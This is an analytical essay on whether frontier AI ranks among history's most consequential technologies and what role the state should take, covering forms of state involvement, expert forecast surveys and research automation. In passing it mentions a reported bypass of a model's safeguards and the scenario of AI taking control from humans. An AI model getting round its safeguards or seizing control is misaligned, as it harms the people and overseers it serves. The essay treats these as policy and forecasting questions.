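# Is frontier AI among the most consequential technologies in history, and what role should the state have in its development?

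## The question, the terms and the steps of the argument

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general AI models at a given time. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. They write prose and software, answer questions in most fields of study and increasingly carry out long computer tasks without anyone checking each step. A few companies build them, nearly all American or Chinese. Some of the people who know the technology best expect it to be as important as electricity or agriculture, or more so. Others expect its effects to be large, like those of the computer and the internet, but to unfold over decades and be manageable through ordinary law.

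People who rank AI among the most consequential technologies in history often conclude that the state should take a larger part in building it, or at least in deciding what companies may build. The argument for that conclusion needs premises beyond the ranking itself, and terms that both sides of the debate use in the same sense.

### What a frontier model is

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that "frontier AI" has no single agreed definition. Definitions differ mainly on whether they include danger. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies adopted at a summit in Seoul in 2024, used a relative test, covering highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) reserved the term for models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. Over time the two tests pick out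 different models. Some models always meet the relative test, but each stops meeting it once newer models surpass it, even if it is still dangerous. Under the danger test, a model can leave the category because society's defences have improved, and cheaper models can enter it because training has become more efficient.

The relative sense is simpler and doesn't assume a view about risk. A frontier developer is then any organisation that develops such models, which is also the definition in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends the term to agents and other systems built on the models, and sets no fixed threshold of computing power. The extension is reasonable because the same model can do much more once someone gives it tools, permissions and a connection to other machines.

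A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network text and code. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The measure of success is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the network gave to the actual next words. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Later rounds of training reward the model for good answers and finished tasks.

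OpenAI published its own record of the loss in November 2026. In *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two leading developers, Parekh (2026) estimates from OpenAI's chart that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026. As it fell, models became able to converse fluently, write useful code and hack at an expert level, and nobody knew beforehand when each ability would appear. A developer can therefore measure the loss precisely and still not know what its next model will be able to do, which makes it harder for anyone in government or industry to decide whether training should go ahead.

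Training takes computing power, data and skilled people. *Certified Safe* (2024) estimated that the total computing power used to train models had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind current frontier models. The largest investment in training was $600,000 in 2017; by 2024 the most capable models cost over $100 million. Companies have since committed far more to computing. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion, though these sums also pay for running the models for customers.

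At first, the training data was text and code in bulk. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, recent gains have also come from good records of how people and models solved particular problems, and from more computing while the model works out its answer. Skilled staff are harder to count and may be the hardest input for a government to control. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that even Beijing, which has far more leverage over its companies than Washington does, must worry that a state-owned developer would lose its best researchers and fall behind despite privileged access to computing.

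### Who the leading developers are

The ranking of the leading AI developers changes from month to month and from test to test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third as of 17 November, based on a mixture of science, coding, office work and general knowledge. Parekh reports Anthropic and OpenAI level on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, measures what users like rather than what a model can do. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Arena's results for the week to 22 November: Google held the top three places, Meta was fourth, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten.

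The list of leading developers is more stable than their ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta lead, and the American group also includes SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's xAI. In China the main developers are Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. The best Chinese models in the Arena ranking stood between 22nd and 30th overall, and one from Alibaba was in the top ten for building web pages.

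Several of the Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 27 October that the gap on its index between the best model overall and the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points to 12. This comparison calls for some caution, because Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests at the same time, and because Moonshot had not yet released the weights of the open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

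### AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most non-physical work. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to or larger than those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human experts in nearly every field of thought.

AGI and superintelligence describe what a machine can do, while transformative AI describes its effect on the world. That effect can lag by years, since hospitals, courts and factories have to buy the machine, learn to trust it and reorganise their work around it. Suppose an engineer predicts AGI by 2029 and an economist predicts no economic revolution before 2050. They may expect the same course of events, in which a model can do most office work by 2029 and employers take two decades to let it. Definitions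 of AGI also differ in strictness, so two forecasts may be ten years apart because the forecasters define AGI differently.

Usage has become even looser in Washington. The White House used the term "super intelligence" for an executive order and an industry accord in September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord's deadlines fall within months, so in practice it concerns the models that companies have now.

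People who agree on every definition still disagree about the speed of diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. They disagree even more about research feedback, the process in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If research feedback is strong, the engineer's date matters much more than the economist thinks.

### Four kinds of state involvement

"More government" could mean many different things here. *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (Il Foglio, 2026) criticises this ambiguity in the programme of Italy's Five Star Movement, which calls for "state-run artificial intelligence". The phrase conflates public funding, creation, management and supervision of AI with one another and with keeping data under Italian governance, which private Italian companies could in principle also do. Dividing government involvement into four kinds avoids most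 of the confusion.

**Oversight** means that private developers build frontier AI, while the state sets rules for them and checks what they do. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

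**Partnership** means that the state takes part in the work of private companies as customer, funder, shareholder or party to an agreement, sometimes with the option of legal compulsion. One example is the White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The accord counts as partnership rather than oversight because no public authority receives reports under it or can impose sanctions, which Görgen (2026) criticises in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*.

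**State-run development** means that a public body or a state-owned company builds the AI. The closest large-scale example is in China, where the commission that supervises the central state-owned companies has pushed them to invest more in computing for AI, according to The Cairo Review. This push concerns computing hardware more than AI models. None of the leading developers named above is a government body.

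**Restriction** means the state slows, pauses or forbids the training or release of certain models. In mid-2026 the US government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad measure.

A small change of wording can move a policy from one kind to another. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. This is partnership because the access is voluntary. If it became compulsory, the policy would be oversight, and if officials could then refuse the release, it would be restriction. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives already believe they are expected to give early access, even though the order makes it voluntary.

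### Ownership and control

Nationalisation, the transfer of ownership and control of a company to the state, joins two things that governments can and do hold separately.

A state can own part of a company without controlling it. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposes that governments hold small stakes in AI companies through a separate public fund, with voting rights capped or suspended and no special power over what models may output. The public would share in the profits while the company continued to make the decisions.

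The state may also control a developer while owning little or none of it. Some reformers favour golden shares, which would let a government veto a company's decision when public safety is under threat. Kim's *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard* discusses them alongside proposals for non-voting public shares, which carry a financial stake but no veto. China hardly needs either kind of share, because it steers private developers through registration of models, security reviews, procurement and the allocation of computing power. In the words of The Cairo Review, it can make a private company serve national purposes "without changing the nameplate on the door". In the Fable 5 episode, the American government likewise cut the availability of a model it owned no part of. Soft nationalisation is the usual name for growing state control through contracts, rules and legal powers without a transfer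 of ownership.

Some sharp disagreements narrow once the two are separated. Kalash writes that the nationalisation of AI "has already begun", while the Cairo Review concludes that the United States is not close to formal nationalisation. Both discuss much the same developments, but Kalash counts subsidies, export controls and minority stakes as nationalisation.

### The argument in five steps

The case for a larger state role usually arrives as a single thought, that something this important cannot be left to a few companies. Spelled out, it has five steps:

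1. Frontier AI is, or will soon be, among the most consequential technologies in history.
2. A few companies decide how it is built.
3. Private decisions about such a technology will go badly in identifiable ways.
4. The state can do better.
5. So the state should be more involved.

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, accepts every step of the argument and takes the last one in its strongest form, nationalization. He likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs cannot be left in charge of it.

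Most people stop earlier or read the last step more mildly. Step 2 can be disputed, because the companies that train models are not the only ones with a say. According to press reports, Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, alerted officials to the trouble with Fable 5. Step 3 requires naming specific failures, and the remedy depends on which ones are named. Common rules might be enough if companies neglect safety because they are racing one another. But if the problem is that a few executives hold too much power, rules that those executives help write may not solve the problem.

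Step 4 compares private decisions with public ones, and defenders of the argument often leave it out. A column in the Hindustan Times' *AI wars* doubts that government has a better answer to the safety risks, and adds that if the companies succeed, Washington may insist on monopolising what they have built. Bad private decisions are a reason for state involvement only where the state would decide better, and the stakes in step 1 make mistakes by either more harmful.

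Step 5 does not specify which of the four kinds of involvement is meant. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, both want the state to set rules for frontier developers, and Il Foglio notes that neither mentioned nationalisation when arguing for this. On another occasion, in March 2026, Altman said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, although he did not think it likely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir suspects that developers talk about government to shed legal liability and secure their finances. He may be right about the motive. That would not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at who drafts the rules.

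Because the argument has five steps, a person can accept the first and reject the last. Adam Thierer does so in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He counts AI among the major technological revolutions and argues that every such revolution has provoked demands for central management. Calling AI a major revolution is a weaker claim than ranking it beside agriculture, but Donald Trump has at least entertained the stronger claim. In October 2026 he remarked that many people think AI will affect human development more than the industrial revolution did, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports, yet he praises self-regulation and says that nobody can hold the technology back. He is a less clear example than Thierer, because he made the remark while setting up a federal unit to keep America in the lead.

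The opposite combination, doubting that AI is so consequential while favouring regulation, is just as coherent. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that talk of world-changing machine intelligence is largely marketing, and they still want stronger rules for the companies that sell it. Governments regulate lifts and food labels without considering them historically important; it is enough that the products can hurt people who have no say in how they are made.

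Kalash does not reject step 1, but he hardly relies on it in arguing for a public role. He argues that companies that receive public computing, energy support or defence contracts should give something back, such as cheap computing for universities or a share of the returns. The same argument could apply to a steelmaker that received public support.

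## How technologies are ranked by consequence, and where experts place AI

Step 1 of the argument ranks frontier AI against all earlier inventions, which requires a measure of how much an invention matters. There are at least four possible measures, and a technology can rank high on one and low on another. People who disagree about AI's place in history may simply be using different measures.

### Four measures of consequence

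Economists usually start from the idea of a general-purpose technology. The 1995 paper *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?*, by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, gives three criteria for one: many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Much of the economic gain comes through those inventions. For example, factory owners gained fairly little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained more once engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

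In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar applied a similar definition to the whole of history and counted about two dozen general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants, the wheel and writing to the computer and the internet. The list also includes lean production, a way of running factories with little stock and few defects. A technology can therefore meet the criteria and still be far less consequential than agriculture, so someone who calls AI a general-purpose technology isn't necessarily claiming that it is among the most consequential in history.

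The growth rate of the economy is easier to measure. A technology may raise output once, when everybody adopts it, or make output grow faster every year. At 2% a year an economy doubles in about 35 years, and at 4% in about 18. After a century the faster economy is seven times the size of the slower one. The industrial revolution ranks very high on this measure because sustained growth in income per head had hardly existed before it.

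Some inventions matter mainly because they change who holds power. A new weapon can let a small state deter a large one, and a new medium can let preachers reach people whom only the authorities could reach before. This kind of change has no agreed unit of measurement, and it can happen while national income barely changes.

The remaining measure is irreversibility, meaning that people could not go back even if they wanted to, or could do so only with sacrifices they would never accept. Small changes can also be hard to reverse. Typists, for example, still use a keyboard layout from the 1870s because relearning would be a nuisance. But when a change is large, it matters a great deal whether anyone can undo it.

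In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone classify AI's effects by how irreversible, broad and deep they are. They call AI narrowly transformative if it causes practically irreversible change in one domain, such as warfare. It is transformative if the change reaches most important parts of life, as electricity did, and radically transformative if it alters human life as deeply as the agricultural or industrial revolution. "Radically transformative" matches the definitions of "transformative AI" above, so a forecast of AI that is "transformative" in their sense may be a considerably weaker claim than it sounds.

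Consequence is also separate from benefit, danger and speed of adoption. A technology could rank equally high whether it did enormous good or enormous harm, and a lift can be dangerous without ranking at all. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that writing took centuries to spread and printing took decades, yet few people would leave either off a list of the great inventions.

### Electricity, nuclear weapons and the printing press

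Electricity ranks high on nearly every measure. It meets all three criteria for a general-purpose technology, it contributed heavily to growth in the twentieth century, and a modern city without it would soon lose its water supply and refrigeration. It did less to change the balance of power between states, since every industrial country acquired it. It also spread slowly. Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but electric motors did not supply most of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920.

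Nuclear weapons have few uses, spawned few inventions in other sectors, and did little for growth. But a state that has them can threaten even a much stronger enemy with destruction, which changed relations between the great powers more than any other invention of the twentieth century. A state can dismantle its arsenal, as South Africa did, but the knowledge of how to build the weapons remains. Nuclear weapons would fall at the narrow level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme, because the irreversible change is concentrated in war and diplomacy.

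The printing press is on Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list, but European income per head grew very little in the two centuries after Gutenberg. The case for ranking it highly rests on religion, science and politics, where it is hard to say how much the press contributed to the changes that followed. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, separate structural consequences, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. The ability to produce thousands of identical texts was a structural consequence of the press. The split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also took translators working in the vernacular and princes willing to protect the reformers.

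Ranking technologies by their effect on growth would therefore put electricity first and nuclear weapons last, while ranking them by their effect on power between states would put nuclear weapons first. The choice of measure also affects policy. Qadri and colleagues argue that people who compare AI with the printing press or electricity usually don't name the property they are comparing, which leads governments to regulate the wrong thing. A minister who hears that AI is the new electricity may think of utilities and price controls, which are the wrong tools if AI affects the balance of power as nuclear weapons do.

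### The Technological Richter Scale

Nate Silver, the American statistician and election forecaster, tried to put all technologies on a single scale in his book *On the Edge*. He borrowed the idea from the scale for earthquakes. The blogger thezvi, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, reproduces Silver's description of the ten levels, which comes to roughly this:

| Level | What it takes | Silver's examples |
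|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | An idea put into practice but never spread | A family's own way of brining chicken |
| 3 | An entry in the official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | Somebody pays for it | An invention sold commercially |
| 5 | Commercial success and importance within a category | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Disruption of one field, with some effects beyond it | Post-it notes (low), the video recorder (high) |
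| 7 | A measurable effect on everyday life; a leading invention of the decade | Credit cards (low), social media (high) |
| 8 | Disruption throughout society; a candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | A permanent change in the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | A new epoch for the planet | Human dominance of the Earth; AI taking that position from humans |

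As with earthquakes, each level on Silver's scale is ten times as powerful as the one below, and events at higher levels are correspondingly rarer. He counts perhaps ten inventions in all of human history at level 9, so anyone who gives AI a substantial chance of reaching that level is saying that it may join them.

Silver uses different measures at different levels of his scale. At level 7 he looks at daily life. At level 9 he includes nuclear weapons because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity, though he concedes that they are an odd case. He is judging them by what could happen, weighted by probability, whereas he ranks agriculture by what did happen. Level 10 depends partly on who is in control, so it differs from level 9 in kind as well as size. thezvi finds it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 and stopping there.

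People disagree about the placements even for technologies whose effects are already visible. Silver put the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, somewhere in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. thezvi thought this absurd and polled his readers, who voted so heavily for the level 6 inventions that he moved the blockchain down to a low 6 at best. Since people can disagree by a whole level about an existing technology, a forecast for 2040 is unlikely to be accurate to within a fraction of a level.

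### What the LEAP panel expects by 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey, since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts had completed at least one of the first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. For comparison, the institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

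The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the probabilities that respondents assigned to levels 5 to 10 for AI's "net impact on human society" as of the end of 2040. The institute first asked the question in summer 2025, and these results come from a second round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Experts on average assigned 35% to level 8, which ranks AI with electricity, 24% to level 9, which ranks it with agriculture, and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters assigned 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Experts therefore consider an impact on the level of electricity most likely, with about a one in three chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's and about a 30% chance of one smaller than electricity's.

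In the first round, experts had put the chance of level 9 or above at 32%, and the public had put it at 22%. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The public's mean rose from 7.18 to 7.25. About 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

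These means deserve little weight. The levels are ordered, but nobody has shown that the step from 7 to 8 equals the step from 8 to 9, so an average has no clear meaning. A group that is certain of level 8 has the same mean as a group split evenly between 7 and 9, although the two expect very different futures. The problem is worse if we take Silver's logarithmic scale literally. If a level 8 technology has an impact of 1, level 9 has an impact of 10 and level 10 an impact of 100. The experts' expected impact is then about 14, and four-fifths of it comes from the 11% they put on level 10, whereas a mean level of 8.06 corresponds to an impact of only 1.15. If each step multiplies impact by three instead of ten, the expected impact drops to about 2.

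The level each person thinks most likely is a safer measure. Among experts who answered both times, the share choosing "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025, with 38%, to "technology of the century" in 2026, with 43%. Both groups moved up, and the superforecasters moved further, but mostly towards level 8 rather than level 9.

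The question's wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. "Net impact" could mean total effect or benefits minus harms, and someone who expects huge gains and huge harms would answer differently depending on the reading. The institute's examples for level 9 include the Industrial Revolution, which was a group of technologies rather than a single one. The deadline also makes answers depend on how soon AI has its effects. A respondent who is sure that AI will rank with agriculture, but only by 2100, should give a low answer for 2040. Electricity would have scored poorly in 1897, fifteen years after Edison's first power stations.

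When the institute asked separately about benefit, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public said they expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. Superforecasters are more optimistic than experts on this question, although they are slightly more doubtful that AI will reach the top two levels.

The same survey suggests that some experts expect AI to change the course of history without meeting a strict definition of AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25%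 chance of its coming by 2039. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 20% chance by 2039, well below the 35% that experts put on level 9 or above by the end of 2040. The comparison is loose because the figures mix medians and averages.

### Does level 9 fit with 4% growth?

The best evidence on the growth measure comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper that surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. The survey was also completed by 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

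Respondents forecast American economic growth four times over, once taking everything into account and once for each of three scenarios, in which AI progress is slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Robots can work in any home or factory, and automated researchers finish in months or days what used to take years. The scenario describes what AI can do, and respondents had to judge for themselves how far employers would use it. Karger and colleagues report the median forecasts of annual growth, with the industry and policy groups combined:

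| Group | All things considered, 2025–29 | All things considered, 2045–49 | Rapid progress, 2025–29 | Rapid progress, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The typical growth forecast of 2.5% is higher than official and private forecasts, which are usually about 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term. Under rapid progress, the experts expect around 4%. They also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attribute about half of that fall to AI. Economists expect the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth by then. Karger and colleagues describe all this as substantial but not unprecedented, since American growth was comparable after the Second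 World War.

A one-in-three chance of level 9 or above is compatible with a forecast of 2.5% growth because the 2.5% is a median. LEAP's experts put about two-thirds of their probability below level 9, so in the middle of their distribution AI matters about as much as electricity. The 4% growth forecast is harder to reconcile with that chance. It already assumes machines that outperform people at most things, yet 4% growth would be comparable to the post-war boom, which few historians would rank with the invention of agriculture.

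Part of the gap comes from what the two surveys measure. GDP growth is only one of the four measures of consequence, while LEAP's respondents could consider all of them. Nuclear weapons are at level 9 on Silver's scale despite having almost no effect on growth, and an AI that took control from humans would be at level 10 whatever it did to GDP. Growth was modest even in the early decades of the industrial revolution, when British income per head rose by well under 1% a year. An expert might therefore reasonably believe that AI will have changed the course of history by 2040 but that most of the growth will come later.

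Medians also leave out the extremes, where a level 9 economy would show up. In the rapid-progress scenario, the typical AI expert's range for growth in 2045–49 ran from 2.3% to 9.3%, with a one-in-ten chance of growth above 9.3%, and some experts forecast growth well above 10%. Economists gave a lower range, 1.0% to 7.0%, and put the chance of the rapid scenario at only 14%.

So the two results are compatible if much of what LEAP's experts have in mind at level 9 lies outside GDP or in the upper range of the growth forecasts. A better test would be to ask the same people how fast the economy would grow if AI reached level 9. Until someone does, the 35% is weak evidence for a specifically economic revolution, but better evidence that informed people take seriously the possibility of some change on that scale.

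### How far to trust these forecasts

In both surveys, the people who responded differed from those invited. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more European than those invited. In LEAP, according to Murphy and colleagues, 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI developers made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. When the two teams gave underrepresented groups more weight, their main results hardly changed.

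That is only partly reassuring. Weighting corrects for traits that researchers can observe, such as age or employer. But people who already think AI matters may be more willing to spend an hour a month forecasting it than others of the same age and employer, and weighting cannot correct for that. I doubt that this accounts for the whole result, because superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their accuracy in other fields, gave nearly the same answers. But they also volunteered, and a good record of forecasting elections and wars over a year or two is weak evidence of skill at judging a technology fifteen years ahead.

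LEAP pays for accuracy where it can. For yes-or-no questions it uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Someone who believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Answers to the impact question can't be scored this way. Murphy and colleagues state that the question will never resolve because it is inherently subjective, and in the first round they offered prizes only for well-argued explanations, so respondents faced no penalty for exaggerating in either direction.

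Murphy and colleagues note that the heads of AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, dates that most of the panel rejects. Such predictions help companies attract investors, staff and customers, so executives have a reason to make them whether or not they are true. This makes the predictions weaker evidence, but it does not show that they are false. Executives also see unreleased models before anyone else, and some of their forecasts are bad publicity, such as Amodei's suggestion that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. LEAP offers a partial check on whether commercial interest skews forecasts. Its industry respondents forecast much the same as its other experts, but the response from the leading developers was low.

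There is better evidence that experts have underestimated what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The set changes over time and is small (a reader commenting on the post put it at 15 problems, so 33% would mean five solved), but the institute had also found that experts underestimated AI on three earlier tests. In spring 2026, it asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. By 8 May, the evaluation group METR had measured 3.1 hours.

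AI's effects can lag well behind its capabilities, so the experts are not necessarily underestimating its impact too. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they expected such AI to arrive at different times. Even if we corrected for past caution by assuming that the rapid scenario is certain, the economists' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s would still be only 3.5%.

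The first version of the LEAP paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, a result that has been widely quoted. The institute had asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will, but only the second thinks "rapid" is at all likely to be the panel's verdict. The institute changed the wording after readers pointed this out, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The error does not affect the figures for levels 8, 9 and 10, because the impact question asked for probabilities directly.

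## The argument that AI belongs in the highest rank

The case for ranking AI with agriculture, or above it, depends mostly on a property that no earlier technology had to the same degree: AI may become able to do the research that improves it. The argument has four premises:

1. AI can come to do most cognitive work.
2. That work includes research on AI itself.
3. The resulting research feedback is strong enough to speed progress up.
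4. Faster progress changes the economy, military power or human control on a historic scale.

An early version of the argument left out the third premise. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or some necessary input may run short, so machines could go on designing better machines forever without an explosion.

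The most prominent recent statement of this argument is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026. It says that an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress are compressed into months or less, "could be the most consequential technological development in history". Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

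Others make stronger claims. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development into years or months. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei imagines 50 to 100 years of progress in biology happening within five to ten. These claims concern science in general, whereas the September paper defines its explosion by the progress of AI alone, so the fourth premise has to connect progress in AI to progress in science.

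### Task horizons and their ceiling

METR, an evaluation group, times skilled people on software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

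GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), GPT-5 reached 214 minutes, and horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is a lower bound, and the trend is now hard to measure for the most capable models.

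The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since put the doubling time at about four months. A working month is roughly 165 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. At that rate, models would reach 165 hours about 14 months after Mythos Preview, if whatever drove the past trend continues.

Even a month-long horizon would not show that AI can do most cognitive work. A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and the horizon for 80% success is several times shorter. The tasks also have a clear goal and a way to score the result, while much professional work has neither. A hospital manager deciding which ward to close, for example, may not know for years whether the decision was right.

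But the argument may not need all of its first premise to hold at the start. AI research resembles METR's tasks more than most jobs do, because a researcher can often run the new program and see whether it trains faster. If AI automates that research first, and research feedback is strong, the feedback could lead to broader abilities. The second premise therefore matters more than the first for the near future.

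### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic has published the most about its own automation. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic's staff merged in May 2026, up from a single-digit share in early 2025. Anthropic said that by August, AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

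Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. The share of code Claude writes is also a poor measure of the share of work it does. If a researcher spends a week deciding what to test and then has Claude write the whole program, Claude has written all of the code but done perhaps a tenth of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a better figure for this purpose, from Anthropic's comparison of its researchers' choices with Claude's about what to do next in AI research. The 2025 models made the better choice 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If the result holds up outside Anthropic, it undermines the common view that models can carry out experiments but lack the judgement to choose them.

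In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

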